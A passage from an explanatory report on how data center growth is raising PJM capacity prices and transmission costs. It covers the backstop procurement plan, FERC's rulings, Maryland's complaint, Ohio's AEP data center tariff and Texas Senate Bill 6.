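Several obstacles keep developers from building new plants in response to the price. An owner who wins an auction 23 months ahead may not be able to get equipment and build in time. PJM has told FERC that its process for connecting plants and large customers is too slow, according to The Vanguard USA. In its report on the first regional shortfall, PJM blamed a surge in data center demand combined with global supply chain problems. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) adds that investors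 are wary because they cannot predict how much data center demand will appear or how PJM will change its rules. Data centers therefore add to the supply problem too, because their developers' uncertain plans make it risky to build power plants for them.

PJM's rules also affected the price. From 2025/26, PJM changed how it credits plants, which reduced the capacity many of them could sell. It recalculated the capacity requirement at the same time, so the net effect is hard to isolate.

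Another rule had a clearer effect. PJM sometimes pays an owner to keep a plant open past its planned closing date because the local grid still needs it. These plants did not have to take part in the auction for 2025/26, even though customers were already paying for them. *Immediate reforms needed to protect customers from next generation capacity market auction*, from the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, estimated that including them could have saved customers roughly $5 billion. PJM has since begun to enter some of these plants in its auctions at a price of $0.

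The $5 billion overlaps with the $9.3 billion that the monitor attributes to data centers in the same auction, just as the effects of the two groups of data centers overlapped in the small example. Either change alone would have moved the region away from scarcity, where each megawatt has a large effect on the price. Adding the two figures would attribute $14.3 billion of the $14.7 billion auction to them and leave almost nothing for all other capacity.

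There is less evidence that owners raised the July price by keeping plants out of the auction. PJM found that they failed to offer 279 MW that the rules required them to offer, down from 1,004 MW in the previous auction.

Data centers remain the main reason demand is growing. They accounted for 5,100 MW of the 5,250 MW increase in forecast peak demand for the 2027/28 auction, according to Calpine Energy Solutions' *PJM’s 2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Clears at the FERC-Approved Price Cap* (2025). In PJM's 2025 forecast, they account for 30 GW of the 32 GW of growth from 2024 to 2030, The Vanguard USA reports. A region with flat demand could have closed some old plants without a crisis, but PJM had to replace them and supply a new industry at the same time, and it couldn't do either quickly.

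### From the auction to household bills

The $16.4 billion is more than customers will lose. PJM points out that some buyers have hedged, or protected themselves against the auction price. A utility that owns 100 MW of plants and needs 100 MW for its customers both pays and receives $325 for each megawatt, so the two cancel out. Other buyers signed fixed-price contracts before the increase. Some utilities stay out of the auction and use their own plants, which supplied another 10,864 MW for 2028/29.

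The same objection applies to the monitor's $6.3 billion, which measures the change in auction charges, not the net loss to households. PJM does not say how much demand is hedged, so its report doesn't allow a precise correction. Some hedges also last longer than others. A utility keeps its power plants for decades, but a retailer has to negotiate a new contract at current prices when its old one expires.

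Data centers would pay part of the $6.3 billion. The 21,470 MW in the forecast is about 13% of the region's expected peak, so data centers would pay around $2.1 billion of the $16.4 billion if they all opened and nobody had a hedge. Other customers would pay about $14.3 billion, which is $4.2 billion more than the auction would have cost without data centers.

This assumes that the new data centers arrive. If none did, existing data centers would be only about 3% of peak demand, and other customers could pay more than $5.5 billion of the increase. PJM can adjust its purchases in smaller auctions held closer to the delivery year, so it might recover some of this money. But it would still be charging existing customers for capacity bought for data centers that may never arrive.

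The average wholesale cost of capacity rose from $6.39 per megawatt-hour of electricity in the first half of 2025 to $19.61 in the first half of 2026, according to Monitoring Analytics. Wholesale power cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in total, and the firm attributes $11.11 of that to data centers' effect on capacity prices. If suppliers passed that on evenly, an average American household would pay about $120 more a year. A household whose utility owns enough power plants would pay less.

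Most of the increase in the cost of wholesale power in that period came from the electricity itself, which accounted for $23.47 of the $38.34 increase per megawatt-hour. Capacity accounted for $13.23. The monitor's estimate excludes any effect that data centers had on the price of electricity or the cost of transmission.

PJM has also published a much lower figure. In July 2025 it estimated that the new auction price would raise some customers' bills by 1.5% to 5% (quoted in Energy Central's *A freezing summer in Valley Forge*). But this estimate covered only the increase from the previous year's price of $269.92 to $329.17. It left out the much larger jump from $28.92 to $269.92, which took effect in June 2025.

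Customers will start paying the July 2026 auction price in June 2028, because auctions are held ahead of delivery. The current price is $329.17, and it will change only slightly in each of the next two years. Capacity should therefore do little to raise bills further until 2029, though it will keep them well above their earlier level.

### The argument over the forecast

The capacity price depends heavily on how many planned data centers PJM includes in its demand forecast. For 2028/29, PJM was short by 6,831 MW of accredited capacity, enough to serve about 7.3 GW of peak demand. There would be no shortfall if 44% of the expected data center additions never appeared.

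There are good reasons to doubt the forecasts. In October 2025 the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025) objected that utilities had asked PJM to include 32 GW of new data center demand by 2028 in its forecast, about as much as recent forecasts projected for the whole country. At the office's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt, developers would have to spend about $960 billion within a few years. PJM seems to have taken some of this criticism into account, since the forecast for July's auction included 16.4 GW of additions.

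According to Charles River Associates' *Grid under pressure*, PJM also lowered its demand forecast for 2027/28 after it had bought capacity for that year in a December 2025 auction. The lower forecast reduced the expected shortage, but the auction had already set the price.

If PJM buys no capacity for planned data centers and they open anyway, the region will have even less in reserve. To avoid this, Monitoring Analytics would have capacity for these data centers bought in a separate auction. PJM has proposed a one-time backstop procurement to fill the existing gap.

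The dispute now extends to PJM's next auction, which covers 2029/30 and is due to run from December 9 to 15, 2026 (Phillips, *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*). On November 27, consumer advocates from Maryland, Ohio, Delaware, Illinois and Pennsylvania asked FERC to postpone the auction until PJM removes data center demand from the forecast or FERC rules on their complaint. They want an answer by December 8, but FERC does not have to meet that date. The market monitor has also called for a delay (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

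PJM's board refused to postpone the auction, arguing that buying less capacity would harm reliability and that the cap will keep costs from rising above current levels. But the monitor warns that data centers could add another $5 billion to $10 billion, according to *Electricity grid watchdog warns of higher prices after delayed PJM market reforms* (Hall, 2026). These predictions are compatible because PJM is comparing the next price with the last one, which was already at the cap, while the monitor is comparing it with what customers would pay without data centers.

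December's auction is the last the cap covers. PJM plans to return to its normal schedule in May 2027 with an auction for 2030/31. Unless PJM extends the cap again, the price in that auction could go well above $325.

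## Can data centers be made to pay for the new power plants?

PJM plans to fill its shortfall with the backstop procurement, a one-time purchase of new supply on contracts of up to 15 years. The White House, the governors of all 13 PJM states and PJM itself say data centers should pay for it. But PJM can bill only the utilities and retailers that serve data centers, and each state decides how those companies pass on the charge. FERC accepted most of the design but suspended it, mainly over how to divide the cost, so PJM had bought nothing by early December 2026.

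### How the plan came about

In January 2026, the Trump administration and the 13 governors issued a statement of principles asking PJM to hold an emergency auction for new power plants. Technology companies would have bid for 15-year contracts, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Biggest U.S. grid to launch emergency power auction for AI boom*, so they would have paid for the plants directly. PJM's board ordered a backstop procurement the same month, but in the version it later adopted, PJM does the buying and bills the companies that supply electricity.

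The White House wanted the auction by September 2026. PJM first scheduled it for March 2027, and FERC's commissioners sharply criticized the delay in April, according to Energy Central's *PJM Continues Grasping at Straws on Reliability Shortfalls*. PJM then moved the auction up to September 30.

On March 4, the White House introduced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Companies that sign it agree to protect consumers from price increases caused by large loads. The Department of Energy interprets the pledge as requiring large loads to fund the power plants and related infrastructure they need. *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* (Howland, 2026) lists seven utility companies in the PJM region that have signed, including Dominion, Exelon and FirstEnergy. The pledge is voluntary, so it protects households only if companies keep to it or regulators write it into their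 rules.

PJM's members considered several designs, but only one, proposed by a coalition of members, won a supermajority. The board rejected it on July 27 because it might not have secured enough capacity, according to National Law Review's *PJM’s Proposal to FERC Targets Data Centers and Other Large Load Customers* (2026). That article wrongly gives the shortfall as about 60 GW instead of 6.8 GW. The 60 GW figure probably comes from PJM's June draft of *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), which projects a gap of 50 to 60 GW over the next decade.

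PJM filed the board's design with FERC on July 31. On September 29, the day before bidding was due to open, FERC accepted the price limit, the length of the contracts and the rules on which plants could take part. But it suspended the plan until February 28, 2027, and questioned how PJM would divide the cost, how much collateral buyers would have to post, and what would happen if a utility left PJM. FERC encouraged PJM to submit a revised plan within 30 days to avoid a longer hearing.

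The Department of Energy supported FERC in an October 7 statement to the commission, apparently the department's first of this kind in at least five years, according to Howland. PJM filed an amended plan on October 29, and FERC did not appear to have ruled on it by early December. If FERC approves it, bidding will open on March 1, 2027, although FERC's commissioners had said that month was too late.

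### What PJM would buy

The procurement covers only new supply, because a contract with an existing plant would pay its owner more without adding any capacity. Developers can offer new generation or storage, and companies can offer groups of customers who commit for the full 15 years to cut their demand when needed.

Plants have until June 1, 2032, to start running, but PJM calculated its procurement target from the shortfall for the year beginning June 2028. Some plants could therefore open four years after the shortage they are meant to fix. PJM would choose the offers with the earliest opening dates first, then the cheapest among those, but the procurement may still do little for 2028/29.

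Each plant would receive the price its owner bid, rather than the single price paid in the regular auction. PJM would limit the average price to $555 per MW-day, so one plant could receive $655 if another of the same size received $455. The limit comes from the top of the demand curve for July's auction before PJM applied the price cap, which is why it nearly matches the $554.72 that PJM estimates the auction would have reached without the cap.

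The contracts mainly top up what the owner of a new plant earns in the regular auction, as PJM's board explains in the July version of *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement*. The owner must offer the plant in that auction at $0, which makes it almost certain to sell. Suppose the owner bid $500 in the backstop procurement and the regular auction price is $325. The owner receives $325 from the auction and another $175 from the backstop. If the auction price later rose to $600, the owner would give back $100.

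This arrangement gives lenders a predictable income to lend against, while the regular auction sets a price for only one year at a time. All the contracts end in May 2043, so a plant that opens in June 2032 would get 11 years of payments. An owner whose plant is late must pay a penalty of 20% of the contract price, unless the only cause is a delay in upgrading the grid. PJM cancels the contract if the plant is three years late.

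PJM would buy 6,831 MW minus any new plants that data center companies or others have already contracted for, new plants in utilities' approved long-term plans, and large power users' commitments to reduce demand. PJM has been trying to match data center developers with power plant developers since the summer, and each contract they sign reduces the amount PJM must buy.

### What it would cost

If PJM bought the full 6,831 MW at an average of $555 per MW-day, the plants would receive about $1.38 billion a year, or $20.8 billion over 15 years. The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* (2026) reaches the same totals and calls them a ceiling. Part of this money would come from the regular auction. The table below assumes the auction price stays at $325.

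| Amount bought | Total paid to the plants per year | Part paid through the regular auction | Part paid through the backstop charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,831 MW | $1.38 billion | $810 million | $573 million |
| 630 MW | $128 million | $75 million | $53 million |

PJM's rules for assigning backstop costs apply only to the last column. Every buyer in the regular auction shares the $810 million in proportion to peak demand. If data centers made up 13% of that demand, as PJM's forecast for 2028/29 implies, other customers would pay about $700 million of that amount. So even if states assigned the entire backstop charge to data centers, other customers would still pay about half the cost of the new plants. They would get some benefit in return, since the plants make blackouts less likely for everyone.

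The backstop charge is also small compared with data centers' effect on the price of existing capacity. The market monitor estimated that effect at $6.3 billion for the July auction, about 11 times the largest charge in the table. The procurement would not refund any of this money. It could lower future auction prices by adding supply, but analysts at the investment bank Jefferies doubted it would do so soon. Before the July auction, they expected prices to reach the maximum even if PJM secured another 10 GW, Utility Dive reported.

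### Dividing the charge among utilities

PJM would divide the backstop charge among zones, which are roughly the service areas of local utilities. Its July plan based each zone's share on the demand growth PJM expected there between the summers of 2026 and 2028, and that share would stay the same for all 15 years. PJM would then bill the load-serving entities in each zone.

FERC agreed that charging zones for their near-term growth could be reasonable, but it was concerned that PJM's measure would miss some data centers. PJM adds certain large new customers to its forecast as adjustments, but its baseline already includes others. Suppose two zones each expect 300 MW of new data centers, but PJM lists only the first zone's data centers as an adjustment. Under a measure based on adjustments, the first zone would pay for all 600 MW of growth and the second for none.

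The shares can make a large difference to household bills. Under the July plan, the Potomac Edison zone in Maryland would have been responsible for 116.5 MW and the Baltimore Gas and Electric zone for 18.9 MW. In *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*, Phillips cites estimates by the state's consumer advocate that these shares could cost households up to $10.63 a month in the Potomac Edison zone but only 39 cents in the Baltimore zone. These upper limits assume that the price reaches its maximum and that households pay the whole charge.

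The amended plan starts from the actual peak in summer 2026 instead of a forecast. Utilities must tell PJM how much firm growth in large loads they expect between then and 2028/29, and PJM divides the cost among zones in proportion to that growth. This should include data centers that the 2026 forecast counted as running but that had not yet opened. Data centers already running in summer 2026 would not add to their zone's share, even though they also use capacity that is now scarce.

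| | July plan | October plan |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for each zone's share | Forecast demand for summer 2028 minus forecast demand for summer 2026 | Growth in large loads from the actual summer 2026 peak to the 2028/29 forecast |
| Opt-out for some municipal utilities and cooperatives | Yes | No |
| Collateral from load-serving entities | $1.5 million per MW | A lower uniform rate, with more flexibility |
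| Who remains responsible after leaving PJM | The company that owns the transmission lines | The load-serving entity |
| Bidding opens | September 30, 2026 | March 1, 2027 |
| Results | By December 2, 2026 | May 10, 2027 |

PJM's other changes, described in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), also respond to FERC's order. FERC had preliminarily found that the opt-out for municipal utilities and cooperatives might be unduly discriminatory, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026). It also found that PJM had not justified its collateral requirement. For the full 6,831 MW, load-serving entities would have had to post more than $10 billion in collateral, about half the total the plants could earn over 15 years. The consulting firm ICF concluded that the amended plan reduces the risks to utilities, according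 to Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026).

### From the utility to the data center

PJM cannot itself allocate the costs of its July plan to data centers, because states control what retail customers such as data centers pay. When PJM announced the plan, The Spokesman-Review reported that PJM would do so. PJM told FERC that the plan's success depends on states protecting their customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

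Under the July design, the local utility would tell PJM how much of the backstop obligation belonged to each customer, and PJM would bill the load-serving entities on that basis. A utility could assign the full amount to new data centers if its state had rules for doing so. PJM acknowledged that where a state had no such rules, it was unclear which customers would pay. If the utility made no assignment, PJM would spread the charge across all demand in the zone, including that of households.

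Suppose a zone has a peak demand of 5,000 MW, including 500 MW from data centers. PJM buys 100 MW for the zone at $555 per MW-day, when the regular auction price is $325. The backstop charge covers the $230 difference, which comes to $8.4 million a year. If the state directs the charge to data centers, they pay all of it. If PJM has to spread it across the zone, data centers pay $840,000 and everyone else pays about $7.6 million.

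All 13 governors have committed to direct backstop costs toward new data centers that neither bring their own capacity nor agree to reduce their demand when the grid is short of power. Such agreement is unusual among states with different politics and amounts of data center growth. But state utility commissions set retail rates, so the commitment won't affect bills until the commissions approve rules to implement it. They could do this through a large-load tariff, a set of rates and contract terms for very large customers.

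Consumer advocates therefore had reason to worry about the early versions of the plan. In *PJM Reliability Backstop Procurement Comments*, the Joint Consumer Advocates objected that PJM's March presentation exposed existing customers to costs they did not cause, and warned that customers might have to pay for plants that turned out to be unnecessary. The October plan partly answers the first objection by tying each zone's share to its large loads, but it still relies on the states for the last step.

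### Why the target could shrink

PJM could buy far less than 6,831 MW in March. Jefferies analysts said in November that the amount could be as low as 630 MW because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads. For lower forecasts alone to explain that drop, utilities would have had to remove about 6.6 GW of expected peak demand, or 40% of the data center growth in the forecast for the July auction.

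One explanation is that an optimistic forecast would cost a utility's own customers more under the backstop plan. In the regular auction, a utility that includes a doubtful project in its forecast raises the cost of capacity for the whole region, and its own customers pay only a small part of the increase. Under the backstop plan, the same project would increase the charge to the utility's own zone. *Key Implications of PJM's Newly Released Proposal for its Backstop Procurement Process*, by the consulting firm Ascend Analytics, predicted that utilities would forecast more cautiously once their commitments carried costs, and that PJM might buy much less than expected.

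Demand forecasts can fall even if companies haven't canceled their data centers. When PJM reduced an earlier forecast, Jefferies blamed delays rather than weak demand. But PJM executives had warned that utilities' forecasts had grown to irrational levels as developers asked to connect new campuses, according to Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom*. These explanations could both be true, since a developer may file several requests for one data center and then open it late.

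The new incentive could also lead utilities to forecast too little demand. A utility that reports only the data centers it is certain about will receive a smaller share of the cost. If more open than it reported, PJM will have bought too little power and the whole region will have thinner reserves. A new registry of large loads, which FERC approved on October 9, should make this easier to detect. It will record the location, power supply and expected growth of every customer of 50 MW or more. According to Mondaq's *PJM Board Directs FERC Filing On Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), PJM will count connections within a mile of each other as a single customer, so a developer can't avoid the registry by dividing a campus.

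### Who pays if the data centers never open?

The contracts commit PJM to pay for the new plants even if the expected data centers never open. In the example above, suppose the zone's share of 100 MW was for new data centers that never open, and the utility has no other new data centers to bill. Its existing customers would have to pay the $8.4 million a year, unless the state had required the developers to make minimum payments or leave a deposit.

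The charge could also rise. If many data centers across PJM failed to open, the region would have spare capacity and the regular auction price would fall. At an auction price of $100, the backstop would add $455 to bring the plants' payment up to $555, and the zone's charge would rise to $16.6 million. Customers across the region would pay less for regular capacity, but only zones with backstop obligations would pay the larger top-up.

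The July plan offered these zones little relief because it fixed their shares until 2043. The Department of Energy wanted PJM to use updated forecasts and track whether each project entered service, so that the customers who benefited from the new plants would pay for them. When PJM announced the amended plan, it did not say whether shares would change after 2028/29. If they do, a zone whose data centers were canceled could pass some of its costs to zones where data centers opened.

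Collateral protects PJM if a load-serving entity goes bankrupt or refuses to pay, but it doesn't protect a household whose utility pays the bill and then recovers the money through its rates. If the collateral is too small to cover a default, the July plan would divide the unpaid amount among the other load-serving entities responsible for backstop charges. Requiring more collateral would reduce their exposure but tie up more of the companies' money.

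### Separate auctions, own power plants and curtailment

The market monitor would go further than PJM and buy all capacity for new data centers in a separate auction. Phillips reports that the monitor found the last four regular auctions were not competitive, mainly because PJM had included forecast data center demand. In the example from the discussion of auction prices, if the older customers had bought their capacity first, they would have kept paying $16,500 a day instead of $35,750, and the data centers would have paid the same amount.

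That is the consumer advocates' main reason to prefer a separate auction. The backstop procurement charges data centers for some new plants, but a separate auction would also stop data centers from raising the price paid to existing plants. PJM would have to require existing plants to sell to existing customers first, or owners would hold their plants back for the more expensive auction. Those owners, including some utility companies, would lose most of the extra income they have earned since 2025.

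Data center companies could object that they would pay more than a factory for the same service. FERC might agree, since it rejected another PJM proposal partly because the proposal appeared to discriminate against large loads. A separate auction could also fail to attract enough supply. The data centers would still be on the shared grid, so the shortage would affect everyone unless PJM could cut the data centers' power first.

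Another option is to require each new data center to bring its own generation, either on site or through a contract with a new plant elsewhere. Consumer advocates have good reason to like this, because a developer that cancels its data center would be responsible for the unwanted plant. Utilities would face less risk of having to collect backstop charges, though they could sell less power to data centers that generate on site. A wealthy developer might accept the cost in return for an earlier connection. Smaller developers would find it harder to finance both a power plant and a data center, and all developers would compete for the same scarce equipment.

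PJM's board has moved toward this approach without strictly requiring it. In January it offered a faster connection to projects above 50 MW that brought their own generation, and proposed curtailment for the rest, meaning that the grid operator would tell them to reduce their demand when power was short, according to Energy Central's *PJM board calls for backstop auction in data center interconnection plan*. From June 2027, new large loads without enough capacity of their own would have had to reduce their demand before PJM used its other emergency measures, and would have received compensation.

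Curtailment can be much cheaper than building plants, because the grid is short of power for only a few hours a year. It also lets a utility sell electricity to a new data center without waiting for new supply. Its value to the data center company depends on whether the company can pause its work or run on backup generators during those hours. A company training a model may be able to wait, but one that runs a service for customers around the clock would have to move the work elsewhere or risk an outage. Backup generators could help, though frequent use might require a stricter air permit.

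On October 9, FERC rejected both the curtailment plan and the rules on bringing capacity. The following week, unusually warm weather and planned maintenance left PJM short of spare power, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. The Department of Energy issued a four-day emergency order that allowed PJM to call on backup generators as a last resort. The federal government can arrange such relief for a few days at a time, but PJM still has no permanent rules for it.

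States could adopt either approach for their own retail customers, since FERC objected to PJM intruding on their authority. PJM is also trying again with a voluntary version. Its November proposal includes a non-firm service, which PJM can interrupt, and PJM has asked FERC to let the service begin on March 16, 2027, The Vanguard USA reports. Developers can still bring their own supply. Each new plant they contract for reduces the backstop target, and the governors have promised to direct the remaining costs toward data centers that have not brought their own supply.

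None of these options necessarily pays for the lines that carry the power. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, largely supports the backstop procurement but objects that PJM would not consider where the new plants are. A data center in Virginia could pay for a new plant in Ohio without paying for the long-distance lines between them (Energy-Storage.news, *PJM targets data centre demand with 6GW backstop auction*).

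## Who pays for the power lines and substations?

Other customers usually pay part of the cost of connecting a data center, even for lines that serve only that data center. Their share depends mainly on whether the utility or PJM planned the line, and on how much power the data center ends up using.

High-voltage transmission makes up about 15% of a household's electricity bill in Maryland, about the same share as capacity, according to *Maryland agencies ask federal regulators to reduce transmission profits*, from the Maryland Office of People's Counsel. Transmission rates at three of the state's utilities are five to six times what they were in 2010. Data centers probably don't explain the whole increase, because that period includes many years before the current boom.

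### How the cost of a line reaches a bill

Utilities generally charge a customer directly for equipment that doesn't benefit the rest of the grid, according to Concentric Energy Advisors' *The Risks of Cost Shifts in Serving Large Loads* (2026). But data centers of hundreds of megawatts connect to the high-voltage system, and utilities usually treat the new lines and substations as part of the shared grid, even if they built them for one customer.

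A utility plans local projects itself. It presents them to a PJM committee but does not need PJM's approval, and all of the cost goes to the utility's own zone. PJM plans the larger regional projects, which keep the wider grid reliable as demand grows, and divides their cost among zones in several states.

In both cases, the company that owns the line recovers its cost through transmission rates. Each year the company uses a FERC-approved formula to calculate how much it needs for maintenance, depreciation, taxes and a return for shareholders. Load-serving entities pay this amount roughly in proportion to peak demand, as they do for capacity, and pass it on to their customers under state rules. But state commissions receive one combined total and can't easily tell which costs came from data centers.

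*Data Centers Are Already Increasing Your Energy Bills* (Jacobs, 2025) describes a Maryland example of this process. A customer asked the utility FirstEnergy for 300 MW as soon as possible. FirstEnergy planned two projects to connect it, costing $20.8 million and $14.6 million. Both then appeared in PJM's 2024 regional plan, which allowed FirstEnergy to include the $35.4 million in the rates all its customers pay.

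### Connections that serve one customer

Jacobs works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that wants data centers to pay for their own connections. The group's *Connection Costs* counts 130 similar projects in seven PJM states in 2024, costing $4.36 billion in total. The customer paid the full cost of only six.

Jacobs (2025) calculated this total in *Connection Costs* by looking through the plans utilities had given PJM to find projects that served a single large customer, matching their tracking numbers to PJM's regional plan, and adding up the costs. Virginia and Ohio accounted for about three quarters of the total. The Union of Concerned Scientists later found another $3 billion for 2025.

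The plans often, but not always, identified the customer as a data center. Some projects are small enough to be for an ordinary factory or warehouse, including eight in New Jersey for customers of 10 to 32 MW. Those eight barely affect the total because together they cost only $14.5 million.

A bigger problem is that the $4.36 billion is the cost of construction, not other customers' losses. Utilities recover construction costs over decades, and the estimate doesn't subtract what data centers will pay through the same transmission rates as everyone else. It shows that utilities rarely charge data centers directly for their connections, but not how large the subsidy is, or whether a data center that stays for 30 years receives one at all.

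Utilities have little reason to change this practice. They earn a return on the money they invest in the grid, so they would make less profit if the data center paid for the equipment up front.

### Regional lines and Maryland's complaint

Regional lines can cost far more than local connections. The 60 Virginia projects on Jacobs's list cost $1.988 billion and serve about 8,260 MW, or roughly $240,000 per MW. Buckeye, an Ohio power cooperative, told federal regulators that about 10 GW of growth in Dominion's zone had led to $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM (FERC, 2026). That is about $1.2 million per MW. Customers in other states pay some of this cost.

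On May 7, 2026, Maryland's consumer advocate filed a complaint with FERC about how PJM divides these costs. The complaint, Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026), covers three rounds of regional projects costing more than $22 billion in total. PJM assigned $2.0 billion of this to Maryland, although it expects most of the growth in demand elsewhere. Four zones, centered on Virginia, Ohio, Illinois and Pennsylvania, account for 80% of the large-load growth that utilities have added to PJM's forecast.

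PJM uses two methods to divide the cost of its biggest lines, mainly those of 500 kilovolts or more. It charges half the cost to zones according to their share of the previous year's peak demand. For the other half, it models how electricity would flow from power plants across the region to each zone, and charges the zones whose power would travel over the new line. It uses only the flow model for most smaller regional lines.

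Suppose PJM approves a $1 billion line because of new data centers in Virginia. A neighboring zone has 5% of the region's peak demand and accounts for 10% of the modeled flow over the line. It pays $25 million based on its share of peak demand plus $50 million based on its share of the flow, even if its own demand has not grown.

PJM's approach has some justification because a high-voltage line, once built, carries power for many customers and can prevent outages in several states when another line fails. FERC has generally treated such lines as benefiting everyone who uses the grid. The Maryland office replies that PJM designed its method for gradual growth in demand across many places, at a time when no single industry could make the region spend billions of dollars in a few years.

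The office estimates that the three rounds will add $1.6 billion to Maryland bills over ten years. The average residential customer would pay $345, or about $35 a year, and the average industrial customer would pay $15,074. The increases start in 2029 and peak in 2033. The added cost is much less than data centers' estimated effect on capacity costs, but it will last longer because customers pay for a line over decades.

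The $2.0 billion is better read as an upper limit on what out-of-state data centers cost Maryland. It includes Maryland's whole share of the three rounds, and the complaint includes a request for PJM to work out what proportion of the projects data centers caused. Jacobs also lists three large connections in Maryland itself, with a combined demand of 1,236 MW.

The office wants PJM to charge the zones where data centers are located for the regional lines those data centers make necessary. In the longer term, it wants data centers to pay up front for the full cost of the upgrades they cause, with appropriate credits, and to pay for their continuing use of the grid. The Maryland congressional delegation supports the complaint.

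State regulators cannot solve this problem alone. If PJM charges Virginia for 60% of a line, Virginia's utility commission can make data centers pay that 60%, but it has no power over the 40% that PJM charges to other states. If the data centers never open, Virginia can require a developer to cover Virginia's share of the unused line, but customers in other states keep paying theirs.

### What Ohio requires from data centers

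State regulators can use a large-load tariff to make data centers in their state commit to paying for the grid. Ohio's tariff, for example, has already changed how much power developers ask for.

AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus, stopped signing up new data centers in March 2023 while it studied how to serve an expected 30,000 MW of new demand. The halt lasted more than two years, longer than officials expect any of the 2026 state pauses to last. In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission approved a special tariff and told AEP Ohio to end the halt. The tariff was based on a settlement that the state's consumer advocate had joined. The commission said the tariff would protect other customers while allowing data centers to thrive (PUCO, 2025).

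AEP Ohio's data center tariff applies to new data centers above 25 MW and to existing ones that expand by more than 25 MW. The law firm Vorys' *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff for AEP Ohio's Data Center* describes the tariff's main terms.

The tariff's most important term is a minimum payment. Each month, a data center must pay for up to 85% of the capacity it reserved, even if it uses less. The minimum under the previous tariff was 65%.

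The contract gives the data center up to four years to reach its full demand, a period known as the load ramp. It then runs for at least eight more years, so a developer may have to commit to 12 years in total.

Collateral protects other customers if the developer runs out of money. AEP Ohio requires more collateral from companies that lack strong credit ratings and cash worth more than ten times the required amount. A large technology company may therefore have to post less than a startup that builds data centers to rent out.

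A data center can leave its contract early starting five years after the load ramp ends, but it must pay an exit fee equal to three years of minimum payments. The shortest permitted contract has only three years left at that point, so the fee would equal what the data center still owed, and leaving early would save money only on a longer contract.

The developer also has to own the site or have exclusive rights to it, and pay between about $10,000 and $100,000 for a study. If it cancels the project or delays it by more than a year, it must reimburse all of AEP Ohio's construction costs. It can ask AEP Ohio to transfer up to 25% of its reserved capacity to another customer, which helps if it has reserved too much.

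### A data center that uses half of what it reserved

Suppose a data center reserves 500 MW but uses only 250 MW. The utility has built equipment for 500 MW and needs $48 million a year to pay for it. It charges an illustrative $8,000 per MW per month, which would raise the full $48 million if the data center used everything it reserved.

| Minimum payment | Demand the utility bills | Data center pays per year | Other customers pay per year |
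|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 MW | $24 million | $24 million |
| 65% of reserved capacity | 325 MW | $31.2 million | $16.8 million |
| 85% of reserved capacity | 425 MW | $40.8 million | $7.2 million |

Ohio's higher minimum cuts the cost to other customers by more than half compared with the old one, but some cost remains. A minimum makes a larger difference if the data center never opens. Without one, the data center would pay nothing, and other customers would have to cover the full $48 million a year unless the utility found another use for the equipment. With an 85% minimum, the data center would still owe $40.8 million of that.

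The example also assumes that the normal charge covers the cost of serving the data center. If the equipment cost $60 million a year instead, other customers would pay $12 million even if the data center used all 500 MW. The Union of Concerned Scientists makes this objection to many of the new tariffs, because a minimum payment ensures that a data center pays its bill but not that the bill covers the costs it caused.

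### What happened to Ohio's queue

Developers asked for much less power once they had to make these commitments. According to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026), projects totaling about 13,000 MW of demand paid for a study, compared with the 30,000 MW AEP Ohio had expected. After the utility told developers what they would owe, they signed contracts for 5,642 MW.

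AEP Ohio attributes the decline to speculative projects dropping out. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, whose members are large electricity users, argues that the 30,000 MW was never a realistic forecast and says AEP has not reduced the forecast it gives PJM. If so, the tariff has shortened the queue in Ohio without changing how much capacity and transmission PJM plans for the region.

The starting figure is doubtful, but more than half of the demand for which developers had paid for a study also disappeared before they signed contracts. A developer that pays up to $100,000 for a study has at least some interest in the site, so the later commitments probably deterred some projects that were more than idle inquiries. Some of those projects may have moved to a utility with easier terms.

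AEP Ohio had signed contracts for 12,219 MW before the tariff, so the lower figure brings the total to almost 18,000 MW by 2035. Its customers' combined peak demand in recent years was between 8,000 and 10,500 MW. About two thirds of the contracted data center demand predates the tariff, so existing customers have less protection if those projects use less power than they reserved.

Manufacturers have challenged the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court, arguing that the commission singled out one industry without enough evidence. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) cites testimony from the manufacturers' own expert that the tariff could create several billion dollars in new costs for customers. It also notes that AEP told investors the minimum payments were increasing its revenue. Higher revenue doesn't show that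 other customers lose, since minimum payments are meant to collect more from data centers.

### Texas's Senate Bill 6

Texas put similar requirements into state law in June 2025 with Senate Bill 6. The law applies to new customers of 75 MW or more in ERCOT. They must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the site, provide financial security and contribute to the cost of their connection. They must also disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead them to abandon this one.

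The law leaves many details to the utility commission and ERCOT. In March 2026, ERCOT's proposed rules for Batch Zero included a requirement to disclose duplicate requests. FERC cited this requirement as a model when it asked PJM to consider a similar rule.

Senate Bill 6 also requires the commission to reconsider how Texas divides the cost of transmission and to amend its rules by the end of 2026. Texas spreads this cost across the whole ERCOT grid according to demand during four 15-minute periods, one at the peak of each month from June to September. A data center can avoid much of the charge by switching to its own generators for those periods, which total one hour a year, and still use the lines the rest of the year. The discount has some justification, because cutting peak demand reduces the need for new lines. But it can be far too large for a data center whose connection required new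 lines regardless of its demand during those periods.

### What FERC wants to change

FERC took up the same problem outside ERCOT in June 2026, when it ordered six grid operators to address five subjects, including preventing cost shifts.

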